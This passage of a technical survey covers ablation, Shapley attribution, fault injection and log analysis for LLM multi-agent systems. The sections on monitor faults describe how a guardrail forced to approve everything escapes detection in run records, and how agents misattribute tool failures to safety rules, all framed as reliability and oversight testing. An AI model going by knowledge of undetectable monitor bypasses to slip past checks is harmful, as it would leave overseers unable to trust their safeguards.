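*PublicAgent* (Montazeri, Feng and Sha, 2025) tested a pipeline that answers questions from public data, such as how common high blood pressure is among adults in the United States. One agent clarifies the question, another finds a dataset, a third writes and runs the analysis, and a fourth writes the report. An orchestrator coordinates them. Using 50 questions and five models, the experiment removed one agent at a time and had the orchestrator do the missing agent's job. A language model then judged each report against the one from the full system.

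The system often produced no meaningful output when the discovery agent or the analysis agent was removed. Without the clarification agent or the report agent, it still produced reports, but they had less detail or contained logical inconsistencies. The discovery and analysis agents therefore resemble veto components, while the other two resemble components that only improve quality.

Judging by the detailed results, the discovery and analysis agents are very important but are not strict vetoes. With GPT-4o Mini, the full system won only 42% of comparisons on factual consistency against the version without the analysis agent, counting ties as half a win. The reduced version therefore did slightly better on that criterion, which it could hardly have done if it had produced nothing. Montazeri and colleagues report 243 to 280 "instances" of complete failure, but they counted these in the judge's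 explanations. The instances cannot be a count of failed runs, because five models and 50 questions give at most 250 runs for each removed agent.

The results for Grok 3 Mini include no figures for removing the report agent. Montazeri and colleagues take this to mean that the model cannot produce a report without that agent. If they are right, the report agent has a veto when the pipeline runs on Grok 3 Mini but only improves quality when it runs on the other four models. The orchestrator substitutes for the removed agent, so the experiment tests whether the system needs a specialist for that agent's job. Every answer still depends on finding a dataset, and a weaker orchestrator might fail at that where a stronger one succeeds.

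### The objection that most subsets fail

Zhu and colleagues argue that Shapley methods do not suit agentic systems. These methods need a meaningful score for every subset of components, but each component in a pipeline depends on the output of the one before, so most subsets, such as those that leave a planner without input, are "either undefined or trivially unsuccessful". They add that the components multiply one another's effects, so the system's performance cannot be divided into independent contributions.

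However, a subset that delivers nothing still has a score of zero. Most combinations in the four-component example fail, yet the Shapley–Shubik index still ranks R and C above A and B. A component has a veto when every subset without it fails, so an experiment that discarded failing subsets as meaningless would lose the evidence of a veto.

Subsets of components that are certain to fail do not need to be run. *HiveMind* (2025) calculates Shapley values for a seven-agent financial trading system. It uses the workflow graph to identify subsets that cannot produce an output and assigns them a value of zero without running them, which reduces the number of subsets to run from 128 to 49. The values stay exact as long as the graph is correct. If the graph omits a bypass, some of those zeros will be wrong, and the error will go unnoticed because those subsets are never run.

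Zhu and colleagues' objection is stronger against the values themselves. When all n components are indispensable, whichever joins last turns failure into success. Each is equally likely to be last, so each receives 1/n of the credit. In a pipeline of four indispensable components that succeeds 80% of the time, each gets 20 percentage points, whether it is an expensive language model or a ten-line script. The values therefore contain no more information than a list of the veto components.

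Replacing components instead of removing them shows differences in their contributions that removal hides. Suppose a system needs two modules to succeed, and each independently succeeds half the time on a baseline model, so the system succeeds 25% of the time. Better models raise the first module's rate to 90% and the second's to 60%, which gives 54% for the system. Removing either module reduces the system's success rate to zero, so each gets equal credit of 27 points. With replacement, the first module's upgrade adds 20 points if it is made first (from 25% to 45%) and 24 if it is made second (from 30% to 54%), because the modules' success rates multiply. Its Shapley value is the average, 22 points, while the value of the second module's upgrade is 7.

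The objection holds for some subsets, which really are undefined. If the removed module was the only source of a file format that the next module needs, the run may fail only because the experimenter did not write a short conversion script. Liu's result for tool use has this problem, since an agent without the submission command might reach the answer but have no proper way to submit it. Before recording a zero, the experimenter should check that the remaining components can still pass their work to one another.

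### Cost and noise

ShapleyFlow needs 15 new configurations for each target model plus the shared baseline, or 136 for nine models. Running each on 1,500 tasks takes 204,000 task runs. Changing one module at a time would need only five configurations per model, but it would measure each module with only one combination of the other modules.

*AgentSHAP* (2025) estimates the importance of an agent's tools by running the agent with a sample of the possible tool subsets. It always runs the subsets that lack exactly one tool and then adds randomly chosen ones. With eight tools and a sampling rate of one half, this takes about 130 evaluations instead of 256. Always testing the removal of each tool is a sensible precaution, because purely random sampling can easily miss a veto in a long chain. AgentSHAP scores each reply by its similarity to the reply the agent gives with all its tools. The scores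 therefore measure a tool's influence rather than its usefulness, and a tool that introduces an error can score as high as one that corrects an error.

*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes a method that needs no reruns. It uses a language model to identify which steps in the record of one run supported which later ones, then calculates Shapley values from those judgements. This avoids nearly all the computation an ablation requires, but the values depend on the model's judgements about what caused what instead of measured effects.

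Detecting small differences also takes many runs, because the results are noisy. With 100 questions and an accuracy of 0.43, the standard error is √(0.43 × 0.57 / 100), or about 5 percentage points. The one-point gap between Liu's two best sets on GSM8K is a difference of one question. Running every configuration on the same questions reduces noise in the comparison, because question difficulty then affects all configurations alike.

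Larger differences can also disappear when runs are repeated. In Liu's first HotpotQA run, the set with everything except memory ranked third out of 32, with an F1 of 0.254. Over ten runs with different random seeds, it averaged 0.170, the lowest of the 11 averages Liu lists. Picking the best of many noisy results also favours lucky ones. Tool use alone scored 0.284 in the run used to select it but averaged about 0.227 in the other nine. It still beat the full set over all ten runs, with an average of 0.233 against 0.177, and a gap that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time if the two were equally good. Most of Liu's other results, including all those on GSM8K, come from a single seed.

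Showing that a component helps is also easier than ranking components by how much they help. *YouRA* (2026), which describes an agent system for automated research, tested four ablations on 30 combinations of model and task. Each ablation significantly lowered the overall score, but the differences between the four were not statistically reliable.

### How many failures show a veto

As in the forced-block test, a single success without the component disproves a veto, but repeated failures cannot prove one, however many there are. If the system would succeed without the component on a share p of tasks, the probability of no successes in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this probability 5%, and it is close to 3/n for large n.

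| Runs without any success | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

After 300 failures in a row, the success rate without the component is therefore probably no higher than about 1%. An operator deciding whether to buy a spare router can treat a router with that result as a veto component. The same arithmetic applies to forced-block tests of a monitor, where 1% may be far too high. If a product generates 1,000 harmful outputs a day, a 1% rate would let ten through even while the monitor refused everything. Even if all 50 of PublicAgent's questions had failed without the analysis agent on a given model, the upper bound on the success rate for that model would have been 5.8%.

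The bound means little unless the full system succeeds on the same kind of task. A full system that solves only 1% of the tasks will fail 300 in a row about 5% of the time. The engineer should therefore choose tasks that the full system nearly always solves. Mixing in runs of the full system also guards against false results from a provider's outage, which would make every removal appear to cause total failure.

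The runs also have to be independent. Thirty tasks repeated ten times make 300 runs, but the repeats add little if the model gives nearly the same answer each time. Yang and colleagues set the models' temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, to zero, so their repeats would be nearly identical, and 300 failures on 30 tasks would support a bound of 9.5% rather than 1%. Different tasks are more useful than repeats for finding a veto, because the system may succeed without the component only on a rare type of request.

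Removing a component can also reduce the score to zero in one combination of components but not in others. On HotpotQA, Liu's agent scored 0.178 with planning, tool use and memory, and 0.000 on 100 questions after losing tool use. It scored above zero in other configurations without tool use, with 0.047 when all five components were off and 0.099 with structured reasoning alone. An engineer who saw only the first two results would probably mistake tool use for a veto component. When a system may not be monotone, meaning that adding a component can lower its score, the engineer has to test the removal from several starting combinations.

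Testing many components requires a stricter bound, since each 95% bound has up to a 5% chance of being wrong. With 20 independent tests, the chance that at least one bound is wrong can reach 64%. To have 95% confidence that all 20 bounds hold, an engineer must raise the bound after 300 failures from 1% to about 2%. The 20 tests take 6,000 runs. Testing all 190 pairs the same way, to find components that can stop the system only together, would take another 57,000 runs, so it makes sense to start with pairs that the diagram shows as each other's backups.

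## Experiments that make components fail

In fault injection, an engineer leaves a component in place, makes it malfunction on purpose and measures the effect on the system's output. In an ablation, the engineer removes the component and usually adapts the rest of the system, for example by deleting a tool from the agent's instructions. After an injected fault, the other components still call the faulty one and depend on what it returns, so the experiment also tests whether the system detects the failure and can recover from it.

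The method is much older than language models. *A Chaos Engineering System for Live Analysis and Falsification of Exception-handling* (2018) describes chaos engineering, in which engineers inject faults into a production system. Netflix's ChaosMonkey, for example, shuts down servers at random to check that the system starts new ones automatically.

### One component, five faults

A component can be missing, respond slowly, return nothing, return malformed output, or give a wrong answer with high confidence, and the ranking of components by how critical they are can change with the fault. In the four-component example, suppose the router R sends 90% of requests to generator A and the rest to B, and tries the other generator if one fails.

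| Fault in A | What R does | What the user receives |
|---|---|---|
| A reports an error | sends the request to B | B's reply |
| A takes 30 seconds | waits | A's reply, late |
| A never responds | waits until a time limit, if there is one | B's reply, late, or nothing |
| A's reply has the wrong format | sends the request to B only if R checks the format | B's reply, or an unreadable one |
| A's reply is fluent but wrong | passes it on | a wrong answer, unless the classifier C blocks it |

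A crash of A has almost no effect here, but wrong answers from A could spoil 90% of what users receive. B protects only against failures that R can detect. Ablating A would give the same result as the first row and make A look replaceable.

A tool can fail while still reporting success. *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (2026) replaces a tool's result with an empty or incomplete response that carries a success code, then looks for refusals that agents wrongly attribute to safety rules. An investigator who believed an agent's explanation would examine the monitor instead of the broken tool.

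Delays can be hard to rank by how much they slow a system. In *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026) added a single one-second delay to ChatDev, a team of agents that writes software. They ran each of 30 tasks five times per condition. A delay in the first model call of the planning phase lengthened the whole run by 48 seconds on average, and a delay in a message between agents lengthened it by 59 seconds. The medians were 13.9 seconds for the model call and 6.6 seconds for the message, which reverses the ranking. A few very long runs must be pulling up the means. Some of the slowdown may also be ordinary variation, because the agents can take a different route through a task each time.

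### Setting up the experiment

A basic experiment has six steps:

1. Choose a boundary where one component hands something to another, such as a model call, a tool call, a message between agents or a guardrail's verdict.
2. Choose one type of fault, and set how often it occurs and how long it lasts.
3. Run a set of tasks without the fault.
4. Run the same tasks with the fault, and confirm from the records that it occurred.
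5. Compare the outcomes task by task.
6. Repeat for other boundaries and fault types, and then for pairs.

An injected fault has to reach the component under study. In *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), Zhou, Zhang and colleagues disturbed the network beneath a group of agents in 3,600 runs, and the agents showed no recorded symptom in 36% of them. An engineer who wants to find out what a lost message does therefore needs to delete the message itself, because the network may resend dropped packets. Even message-level faults sometimes fail to reach their target. This happened with 318 of the 16,200 that the study scheduled, and the analysis excludes those runs.

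How long a fault lasts can matter more than how often it occurs. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) tested agents in a setting where 17.5% of tool calls fail. If those failures are independent and temporary, three attempts in a row all fail only 0.5% of the time, whereas a permanent fault makes every retry fail.

The clean runs should pass through the same injection software with the fault switched off, so that any side effects of the software appear in both sets. Zhou and colleagues measure damage as

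loss = (faulted runs that fail although the matched clean run succeeds) / (faulted runs whose matched clean run succeeds).

Comparing each faulted run with only one clean run can mislead. If an agent normally solves each task 80% of the time, a harmless fault will appear to make about 20% of runs fail, though those runs would have failed without it. Repeated clean runs measure this background failure rate. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026), which flips bits in a model's weights, uses 8 to 13 clean runs and 15 to 25 faulted runs for each task.

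### Lost and damaged messages

Zhou and colleagues compared three layouts in over 29,000 runs on 100 tasks from five areas, including online shopping, website administration and software repair. In the sequential layout, a planner instructs a worker, whose evidence goes through a verifier to a final decision agent. The flat layout adds a direct path from the worker to the decision agent. In the hierarchical layout, a supervisor both delegates to the worker and judges the worker's evidence.

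The experiment interfered with messages at three boundaries: requests for work, observations that come back from a tool or website, and the handover of finished evidence. The most damaging boundary depended on the layout and the task. These are the success rates on administration tasks with DeepSeek V4 Flash when one kind of message went missing, counting only cases in which the clean run succeeded:

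| Layout | Request lost | Observation lost | Evidence lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 90.7% | 72.2% | 0% |
| Hierarchical | 94.6% | 62.5% | 0% |
| Flat | 87.0% | 75.9% | 94.4% |

According to the records, runs often recovered from a lost observation because they browsed the website repeatedly, although nobody had added this as a backup. Of 110 runs that lost an observation in the sequential and hierarchical layouts, 82 later received another table of data from the website, and 74 of those succeeded. All 28 runs without a later table failed. Browsing was over after the evidence handover, so only the direct path in the flat layout could help from then on.

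On software repair, workplace tasks and Reddit tasks, a lost request or observation was fatal in every layout because the agents never went back for the missing information. The direct path could not help, since it starts only once the worker has produced its evidence. It also copies that evidence before the experiment injects the handover fault, so the copy is protected by design. The flat layout's high scores therefore show the value of a path that a fault misses, but are little evidence of how often real faults would miss it.

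Damaging the messages gave different rankings again. In the flat layout, corrupted evidence made 99.6% of shopping tasks fail but only 3.1% of software repairs. Evidence with parts missing made 53% of shopping tasks and all software repairs fail. Some of these failures may not have harmed a user, because the scoring can require proper evidence as well as a correct answer. One Reddit run counted as a failure even though its final answer was right.

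Partial evidence was also the hardest fault for the agents to notice. Among failures with complete records, 76.2% of those caused by partial evidence produced no immediate warning, while those caused by evidence that never arrived always produced one.

### Broken tools

Agents often reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside software. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) based the faults it injected on 57,240 discussion threads from the bug trackers of 1,774 open-source MCP projects. A language model sorted the reported failures into explicit errors, slow responses, missing responses, badly formatted output, wrong output and minor mistakes. The injection software then drew faults in the same proportions. Permanent faults made up 91% of the mix, and permanent explicit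 errors alone made up 66%.

The experiment covered 25 tasks, three agent frameworks, two models, three conditions and three random seeds, for 1,350 runs. Faults cut the average task-completion score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, but 88% to 97% of runs still finished, depending on the model and framework. The tools were therefore pivotal to the quality of the result far more often than to whether a run finished. An operator who tracked only whether runs finished would have seen a small decline.

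The study made only tool calls fail, so its results cannot be used to rank tools against other boundaries. It also does not report the damage for each type of fault. The results are little help in identifying which individual tool is critical, because a permanent fault hit every tool, usually from the first call onwards, and an agent that switched tools met the same fault again. In one framework, 68% of failed calls led to a different tool, while agents in the other two more often stopped calling tools and answered with what they had.

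The score fell by 97% on a task that needed live data about video games but by only 19% on unit conversion. In one conversion run, the agent called no tool, calculated everything from memory and scored 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task. The conversion tool was therefore not a veto component for that task, even if it looked like one in the workflow diagram.

Gupta's tests did much less damage. They covered scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping, and checked the final state of a simulated database instead of using a model to grade the answer. Each type of fault was tested in 80 runs. Rate limits (a service's refusal to accept more requests for a while) were the most damaging, and agents still succeeded in 75 runs. Temporary timeouts were the least damaging, with 79 successes. Gupta attributes the difference to agents that gave up after hitting a rate limit instead of waiting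 and trying again. But a gap of four runs would arise by chance about one time in five, so the ranking is uncertain.

The two agent designs also recovered at different rates. ReAct, which alternates reasoning with actions, recovered from 38 of 47 faults. Reflexion, which adds a step in which the agent reviews its failures, recovered from 35 of 52. The samples are too small to show that the extra step does harm, but there is no sign that it helps.

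### A monitor that approves everything

One fault makes a monitor approve every output, whereas the forced-block test described earlier makes it refuse every output. In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) include this approval fault in AgentChaosBench, which covers tools, model calls, guardrails and messages between agents. They injected ten types of fault into five applications, with five inputs each, and added 25 fault-free runs, for a total of 275 records.

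The benchmark measures whether a language model can identify the fault from the record of a run, not how much each fault damages the outcome. It therefore cannot show which boundary is the most critical, but it does show which faults are likely to go unnoticed. Each of five models listed a failed tool among its three best guesses in at least 23 of 25 cases, but none did so for a bypassed guardrail in more than one of 25.

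A record from a normal run on the same input did not help. Zhang and colleagues explain that a forged "pass" looks the same as a real one unless the reader knows that the guardrail should have blocked the request. An operator who relies on such records could run for weeks with a monitor that no longer checks anything. It is more dependable to regularly send the monitor known harmful examples and confirm that it blocks them.

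An engineer can also measure the damage by forcing C to approve a set of harmful requests and comparing how many harmful outputs reach the user with how many do when C works normally. If the generators decline nearly all the requests by themselves, C adds little protection on that set.

### Whether more capable models cope better

The three studies that measured outcomes found little benefit from changing the model. Zhou and colleagues compared 1,408 faulted cases across every model and layout they used. Changing the model rescued 0.2% to 4.5% of failures, while changing to the flat layout rescued 19.3% to 27.0%. This is plausible for lost messages, since a model can't use information it never receives. The model mattered more when information got through. In the flat layout, the loss ranged from 36.8% to 61.6% depending on the model.

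Iannillo and colleagues compared two versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. When faults occurred, the larger model did not keep a larger share of its fault-free score than the smaller one, but the uncertainty was wide enough that either could have a considerable advantage. The larger model finished 91.1% of its runs with faults, compared with 95.6% for the smaller model. In Gupta's tests, GPT-4o cost 82 times as much as Gemini 2.0 Flash and was 0.6 percentage points less reliable, a difference too small to be meaningful.

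None of these studies tested the strongest models available in 2026. Such a model might identify a fault as permanent. Iannillo and colleagues did not see this in any of the reasoning records they examined. In one run, a model called the same failing tool 12 times in a row.

### Damage is not the same as risk

Fault injection measures what happens if a fault occurs, but the risk also depends on how often it occurs. Suppose a lost handover always ruins a task but happens once in 100,000 tasks, and a stale search result ruins only one task in five but happens once in 100. Stale search results then cause 200 times as many failures as lost handovers, although lost handovers look worse in the experiment. The fault rates have to come from records of real outages and errors.

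Even a realistic mix of faults does not show how often tools fail. Iannillo and colleagues matched their mix to bug reports, which show only how common each type of fault is among reported failures. People are also more likely to report a fault that persists than one that disappears on the next attempt, so the researchers treat their mix as a stress test.

An experiment also covers only the faults that someone thought to include. Iannillo and colleagues acknowledge that their software never cuts off part of a tool's response, which was the kind of fault most likely to pass without warning in the experiments on messages. Zhou and colleagues leave out errors that start in a model's own reasoning, so their results do not cover a worker that misreads a page and confidently reports the wrong content.

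### Failing two components at once

Testing one fault at a time misses redundant pairs such as generators A and B, because each takes over when the other crashes. Many experiments test only single faults. For example, *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations* (2026) injects only one fault per scenario.

Zhou and colleagues ran one of the few direct tests of joint failure. In the flat layout, they corrupted the evidence along one path, and all 18 runs succeeded. When they corrupted it along every path, all 18 failed. The verifier's path and the direct path therefore behave like a joint blocking set, although 18 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 15%.

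The same study shows how a spare can hide a fault. In another set of flat-layout runs, every faulted run succeeded, yet in 97.2% of them an agent accepted incorrect evidence at some step. The final result did not reveal the error because the decision agent also had the evidence from the direct path. If that path had failed too, the error could have decided the outcome.

Testing pairs takes even more runs here than in removal experiments, because each component can fail in several ways. A system with ten injection points and five fault types has 50 single faults but 1,125 pairs of faults at different points. At 30 runs each, the single faults need 1,500 runs and the pairs need 33,750. Random injection rarely produces a given pair. If components A and B each fail independently on 1% of calls, both fail on only one call in 10,000.

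Engineers can run fewer tests by using each successful recovery to choose the next one. In the example, the engineer crashes A, finds in the record that B supplied the reply, and then crashes both, which identifies the cut set {A, B} in two tests. Zhou and colleagues cite a similar established technique, lineage-driven fault injection, which targets the dependencies whose loss is most likely to spoil a result. The engineer has to confirm that both faults occurred, because a fault in the first component may end the run before the second is due to fail.

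Repairs need to be tested in the same way. *AgentCheck* (2026) lets a developer reproduce a failure, add a fix and rerun the agent against the identical fault. A fix that sends requests to B when A fails will pass that test, but the test doesn't cover A and B failing together. Zhou and colleagues saw the same kind of gap in a safeguard that checked evidence and requested it again if something was wrong. In the sequential layout, the safeguard rescued all 18 runs when only the first delivery was corrupt, but none when the replacement was corrupt too.

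A fault in a shared component can make two components fail at once. If the generator A and its monitor C both run on the base model M, corrupting M's weights affects both. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* corrupts the weights of a single agent's model.

Monitors under a two-of-three rule also need testing in pairs, because one faulty monitor cannot release an output that the other two refuse.

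## Inference from logs and execution traces

Every experiment described so far requires someone to remove, replace or break a component, and operators often cannot do this. If a component belongs to an outside provider, the customer can stop calling it but cannot switch off a classifier inside it or prevent an update between two runs. Experiments can also be too expensive, since the ShapleyFlow design described earlier takes 204,000 task runs to test nine models. On a live product, removing a monitor exposes users to whatever it would have blocked, and making it refuse everything causes an outage. To explain a past result, an operator can rerun the same request, but this may not reproduce the result because models vary their wording and web pages change.

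Operators have several kinds of records. A router's log lists which model handled each request, and some routers also store weights that they adjust based on which models succeed. An execution trace lists the steps of one run in order, with the agent that acted at each step, the messages it received and the results of its tool calls. Monitors may log their verdicts, and a delivery log shows what left the system.

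### Reading a router's preferences

A router's learned weights show how strongly it favors each component. *Multi-Resolution Attribution from Adaptive Routing State* (Armstrong, 2026) turns these weights into an attribution called BOHM, for "byproduct of hierarchical metadata". It applies to routers that choose in stages, for example first a group of models and then a model within that group. The weights at each choice add up to 1, and a component's share, or "mass", is the product of the weights along the path to it.

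Suppose a router gives a weight of 0.6 to a group of coding models and 0.4 to a group of general ones. Within the coding group the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, and within the general group they are 0.25 and 0.75. The masses are:

- first coding model: 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42
- second coding model: 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18
- first general model: 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10
- second general model: 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30

The four masses add up to 1, and those of the two coding models add up to 0.6, the weight of their group. An operator can therefore report shares for groups or for single models, and the two reports will be consistent.

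The meaning of a weight depends on how the router learns. In Armstrong's main test, the router's only feedback is whether the model it chose succeeded. A success moves that model's weight 5% of the way towards 1, and a failure takes away 5% of the weight and divides it among the alternatives. A weight of 0.7 becomes 0.715 after a success and 0.665 after a failure. With two models, each weight settles in proportion to the other model's failure rate. If one succeeds 80% of the time and the other 60%, their weights end up near 2/3 and 1/3, so the router keeps sending many requests to the worse model.

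The test used 18 language models and 880 programming problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark. The models' pass rates ranged from 6.8% to 80.0%. For each problem, the router picked one model and received only that model's result. Armstrong compared the models' rankings by BOHM mass and by pass rate using Kendall's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings put every pair in the same order and −1 when they reverse every pair. The same comparison for exact Shapley values used every model's result on every problem.

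| Ranking | Correlation with pass rates | Model runs |
|---|---|---|
| BOHM, one pass through the problems | 0.739 | 880 |
| BOHM, average of 20 passes | 0.928 | 17,600 |
| Exact Shapley values | 0.980 | 15,840 |

A correlation of 0.739 means that BOHM puts about 87% of pairs in the same order as the pass rates do, compared with about 99% for Shapley. Neither figure directly measures how well BOHM and Shapley agree.

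One pass needs an eighteenth of the runs that the Shapley calculation needs, and an operator whose router already stores such weights gets the masses without extra runs. Averaging 20 passes takes more runs than testing every model on every problem, although many are repeats and only 9,323 different results are required. Armstrong advises against presenting the comparison as a computational advantage for BOHM, because the Shapley values are easy to calculate once all the results exist. The Shapley calculation treats a problem as solved if any available model solves it, so the models that solve it share the credit equally, with each getting a quarter if four of the 18 succeed.

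The test also favoured BOHM because Armstrong grouped the models by their pass rates on the same problems. With random groups, the correlation for one pass fell from 0.739 to 0.507. Grouping by scores on a different benchmark worked about as well as the original grouping, so an operator needs groups of similar models but can form them without results from the same task.

Masses for single components are less certain than masses for groups, because weights further down the tree are learned from fewer requests. Armstrong also applied BOHM to simulated routing over four real mobile phone networks, divided into regions, sites and cells. The masses matched measured quality best at the site or region level in 166 of 167 comparisons, and at the cell level in the other one.

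### Heavy use and ready substitutes

A component can handle most requests without being pivotal. In the earlier fault example, the router R sends 90% of requests to generator A, so A's mass is 0.9. But at the working rates used earlier, A is pivotal for delivery only about 10% of the time, because B can usually take over.

R and C have a veto, but BOHM does not show this, because a step with no alternative has a fixed weight of 1 and does not affect the product. The masses therefore rank only components that compete for requests, which are the ones most likely to have a substitute.

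In a second test, Armstrong measured how far a router's preferences can differ from its components' contributions. Five language models each attempted seven benchmarks, choosing one of five other models as a tool for each problem. Armstrong then repeated the problems with every possible set of available tools to calculate Shapley values. Across the 35 combinations of model and benchmark, the correlation between BOHM and Shapley rankings ranged from −0.80 to 1.00. It averaged 0.22 in the nine cases where the most-used tool was also the best, and about 0.01 in the other 26.

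In one case, GLM-5.1 sent 69% of programming problems to DeepSeek-V3.2, although gpt-oss-120b did better on the same problems. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the largest mass (0.36, against 0.30 for gpt-oss-120b), but gpt-oss-120b had the larger Shapley value (0.29 against 0.26). Mass and Shapley value differed more for Qwen3-Coder-480B, at 0.04 and 0.19. GLM-5.1 rarely chose that model, so the routing record contained little evidence of what it could do.

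Outages recorded in logs can sometimes serve as experiments. If model A was down for an hour and model B answered the requests, A does not have a veto over delivery. Comparing success rates from the same log is riskier, because many routers send different requests to different models. Suppose a strong model solves 95% of easy requests and 60% of hard ones, while a weak model solves 90% and 30%. If 80% of the strong model's requests are hard but only 5% of the weak model's are, the log shows success rates of 67% for the strong model and 87% for the weak one. Armstrong's routers do not use the content of a request, and BOHM would need to be extended to cover routers that do.

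### Attribution from the text of one run

A trace contains far more than a routing log, because it includes what the agents wrote. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* uses this text to calculate Shapley values without rerunning anything. Its algorithm, SLIC, works backwards from the parts of the final answer that earn marks:

1. A language model identifies the earlier statements on which each part rests, then the statements behind those, until it reaches statements with no earlier source.
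2. The algorithm notes which agent made each step from one statement to the next.
3. For each part of the answer, it finds the sets of agents whose steps are enough to support it, and discards any set that contains a smaller sufficient one.
4. It divides the marks for each part by the Shapley value of the resulting rule.

The sets left after step 3 are minimal winning sets, so SLIC in effect reconstructs a delivery rule from one run. Suppose a researcher agent finds a fact, an editor agent rephrases it, and a writer agent uses the original fact in the answer. The researcher and writer together are enough without the editor, so they get half the credit each and the editor gets none. If two researchers had separately supplied the fact and the writer could have used either version, the writer would get 2/3 of the credit and each researcher 1/6.

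SLIC can credit a substitute only if the substitute took part in the run. When A writes a reply while B is idle, the trace contains no text from B, so the reconstructed rule makes A indispensable.

The paper proves that its values equal the ordinary Shapley values under three conditions: whether a set of agents earns the marks depends only on which agents are in it, not on their order; the trace shows every dependency; and no agent's contribution masks another's. An idle backup violates the second condition.

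The main experiment used 50 medical questions from HealthBench, a benchmark that scores answers against a list of criteria. For each question, three agents solved separate parts, and the system combined their answers. The researchers chose this arrangement because it meets the conditions of the proof. They calculated reference values by running all seven non-empty subsets of the agents.

| Method | Correlation with exact Shapley values | Model calls per case |
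|---|---|---|
| SLIC | 0.814 | 13.7 |
| Removing one agent at a time | 0.575 | 54.8 |
| Asking a language model to judge the whole run | 0.479 | 13.7 |
| Running every subset | 1 | 95.9 |

SLIC used 85.7% fewer calls than running every subset, because it needed one run instead of seven. With four agents, it would need one run instead of 15, a 93.3% reduction. SLIC found the right support for 150 of the 175 criteria that the researchers checked. One common mistake was missing that either of two agents could have satisfied a criterion, which makes a replaceable agent look more necessary than it is. The analysis excludes criteria on which the grading model gave inconsistent results between runs, so real grading would probably add more error.

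A further experiment covered four workflows with more complicated roles, for which nobody knows the correct values. The researchers instead corrupted each agent's output and measured how far the score fell. For medium and strong corruption, the ranking of agents by score drop had an average correlation of 0.868 with the ranking by SLIC. The exceptions matter for finding vetoes, because some agents contributed little to the content but had enough control over the workflow that corrupting their output made it collapse.

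A shortcut is to show a language model the trace and ask what would have happened without a given agent. *Agents That Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared such predictions with real removals in PlanCraft, a planning benchmark based on the game Minecraft. The predictions were wrong in 30% to 52% of cases, mostly because the model predicted success when the reduced system failed. An operator who trusted them would overlook indispensable agents. A more capable judge did not reliably help, since GPT-5.4 did no better than GPT-5-mini. On HealthBench, SLIC did much better than a judgement of the whole run, possibly because it has the model answer smaller questions about whether one statement rests on another.

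To explain why an agent took a particular action, *The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replays the trace to the agent's own model one step at a time and records how probable the action becomes after each step. A step's score is the increase in the logarithm of that probability. If a step raised the probability of a refund from 2% to 60%, for example, its score would be log(30), or about 3.4. The method then removes individual sentences from high-scoring steps to find which sentences mattered. In one of the paper's examples, an agent issues a refund to a customer who asked about a late delivery, because the agent's memory contains an earlier refund that earned a high rating.

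This method requires the model's probabilities, which an outside provider may not disclose. Qian and colleagues tested it on nine runs, eight of which they designed themselves. If two steps both contain the decisive fact, the earlier one raises the probability of the action and the later one adds little. The later step would then look irrelevant, even though it could have caused the action without the earlier one.

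### Finding the step that caused a failure

Failure localisation is the task of finding which agent and which step caused a run to give a wrong answer. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Who&When dataset for testing methods that do this. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems, on questions that require web research and tool use. *Who Broke the System?* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that 126 of the runs come from automatically generated teams and average 8.6 steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system of five agents, and average 50 steps.

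Three experts labelled the agent and step responsible for each failure. They looked for the earliest "decisive error", a mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success, and judged this by reading the logs, without rerunning the systems. The labelling took about 84 hours in total, or 27 minutes per failure, and the experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels before discussing them.

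Zhang and colleagues tested three ways for a language model to find the error in a log. The model could read the whole log at once, judge one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly decide which half of the log contained the mistake. The best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent responsible and 14.2% for naming the exact step.

In AgentLocate, the method of Xia and colleagues, one language model proposes an agent and a step, three evaluators check the proposal, and their votes count in proportion to their stated confidence. The researchers then use this feedback to train the proposing model. They describe its average accuracy at naming the agent as above 50%, which understates the results on the automatically generated teams, where the eight combinations of model and reading method range from 38% to 69% and average about 58%.

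*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) is newer and did considerably better. It first uses a language model to map which steps used the results of which earlier ones, then traces suspicious steps forwards and backwards along those connections. In one run, a web agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12. An assistant compared two rankings at step 16 but left out a film that belonged in both, and at step 19 the system reported five shared films instead of six. DeFA attributed the error to step 16, because the table from step 12 contained the missing film and step 19 only repeated the result.

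| Method and test set | Agent named correctly | Step named correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, best results on Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| AgentLocate, average on generated teams | 58% | 27% |
| AgentLocate, average on Magentic-One | 54% | 23% |
| DeFA, best model on Who&When | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| DeFA, same model on Who&When Pro | 85.4% | 80.3% |

The rows are not directly comparable because the studies used different models and different parts of the data. AgentLocate's percentages imply test sets of 42 and 24 failures, so one case changes a result by 2 to 4 percentage points. On Magentic-One, GPT-4o named one more agent correctly by reading the whole log than it did with AgentLocate.

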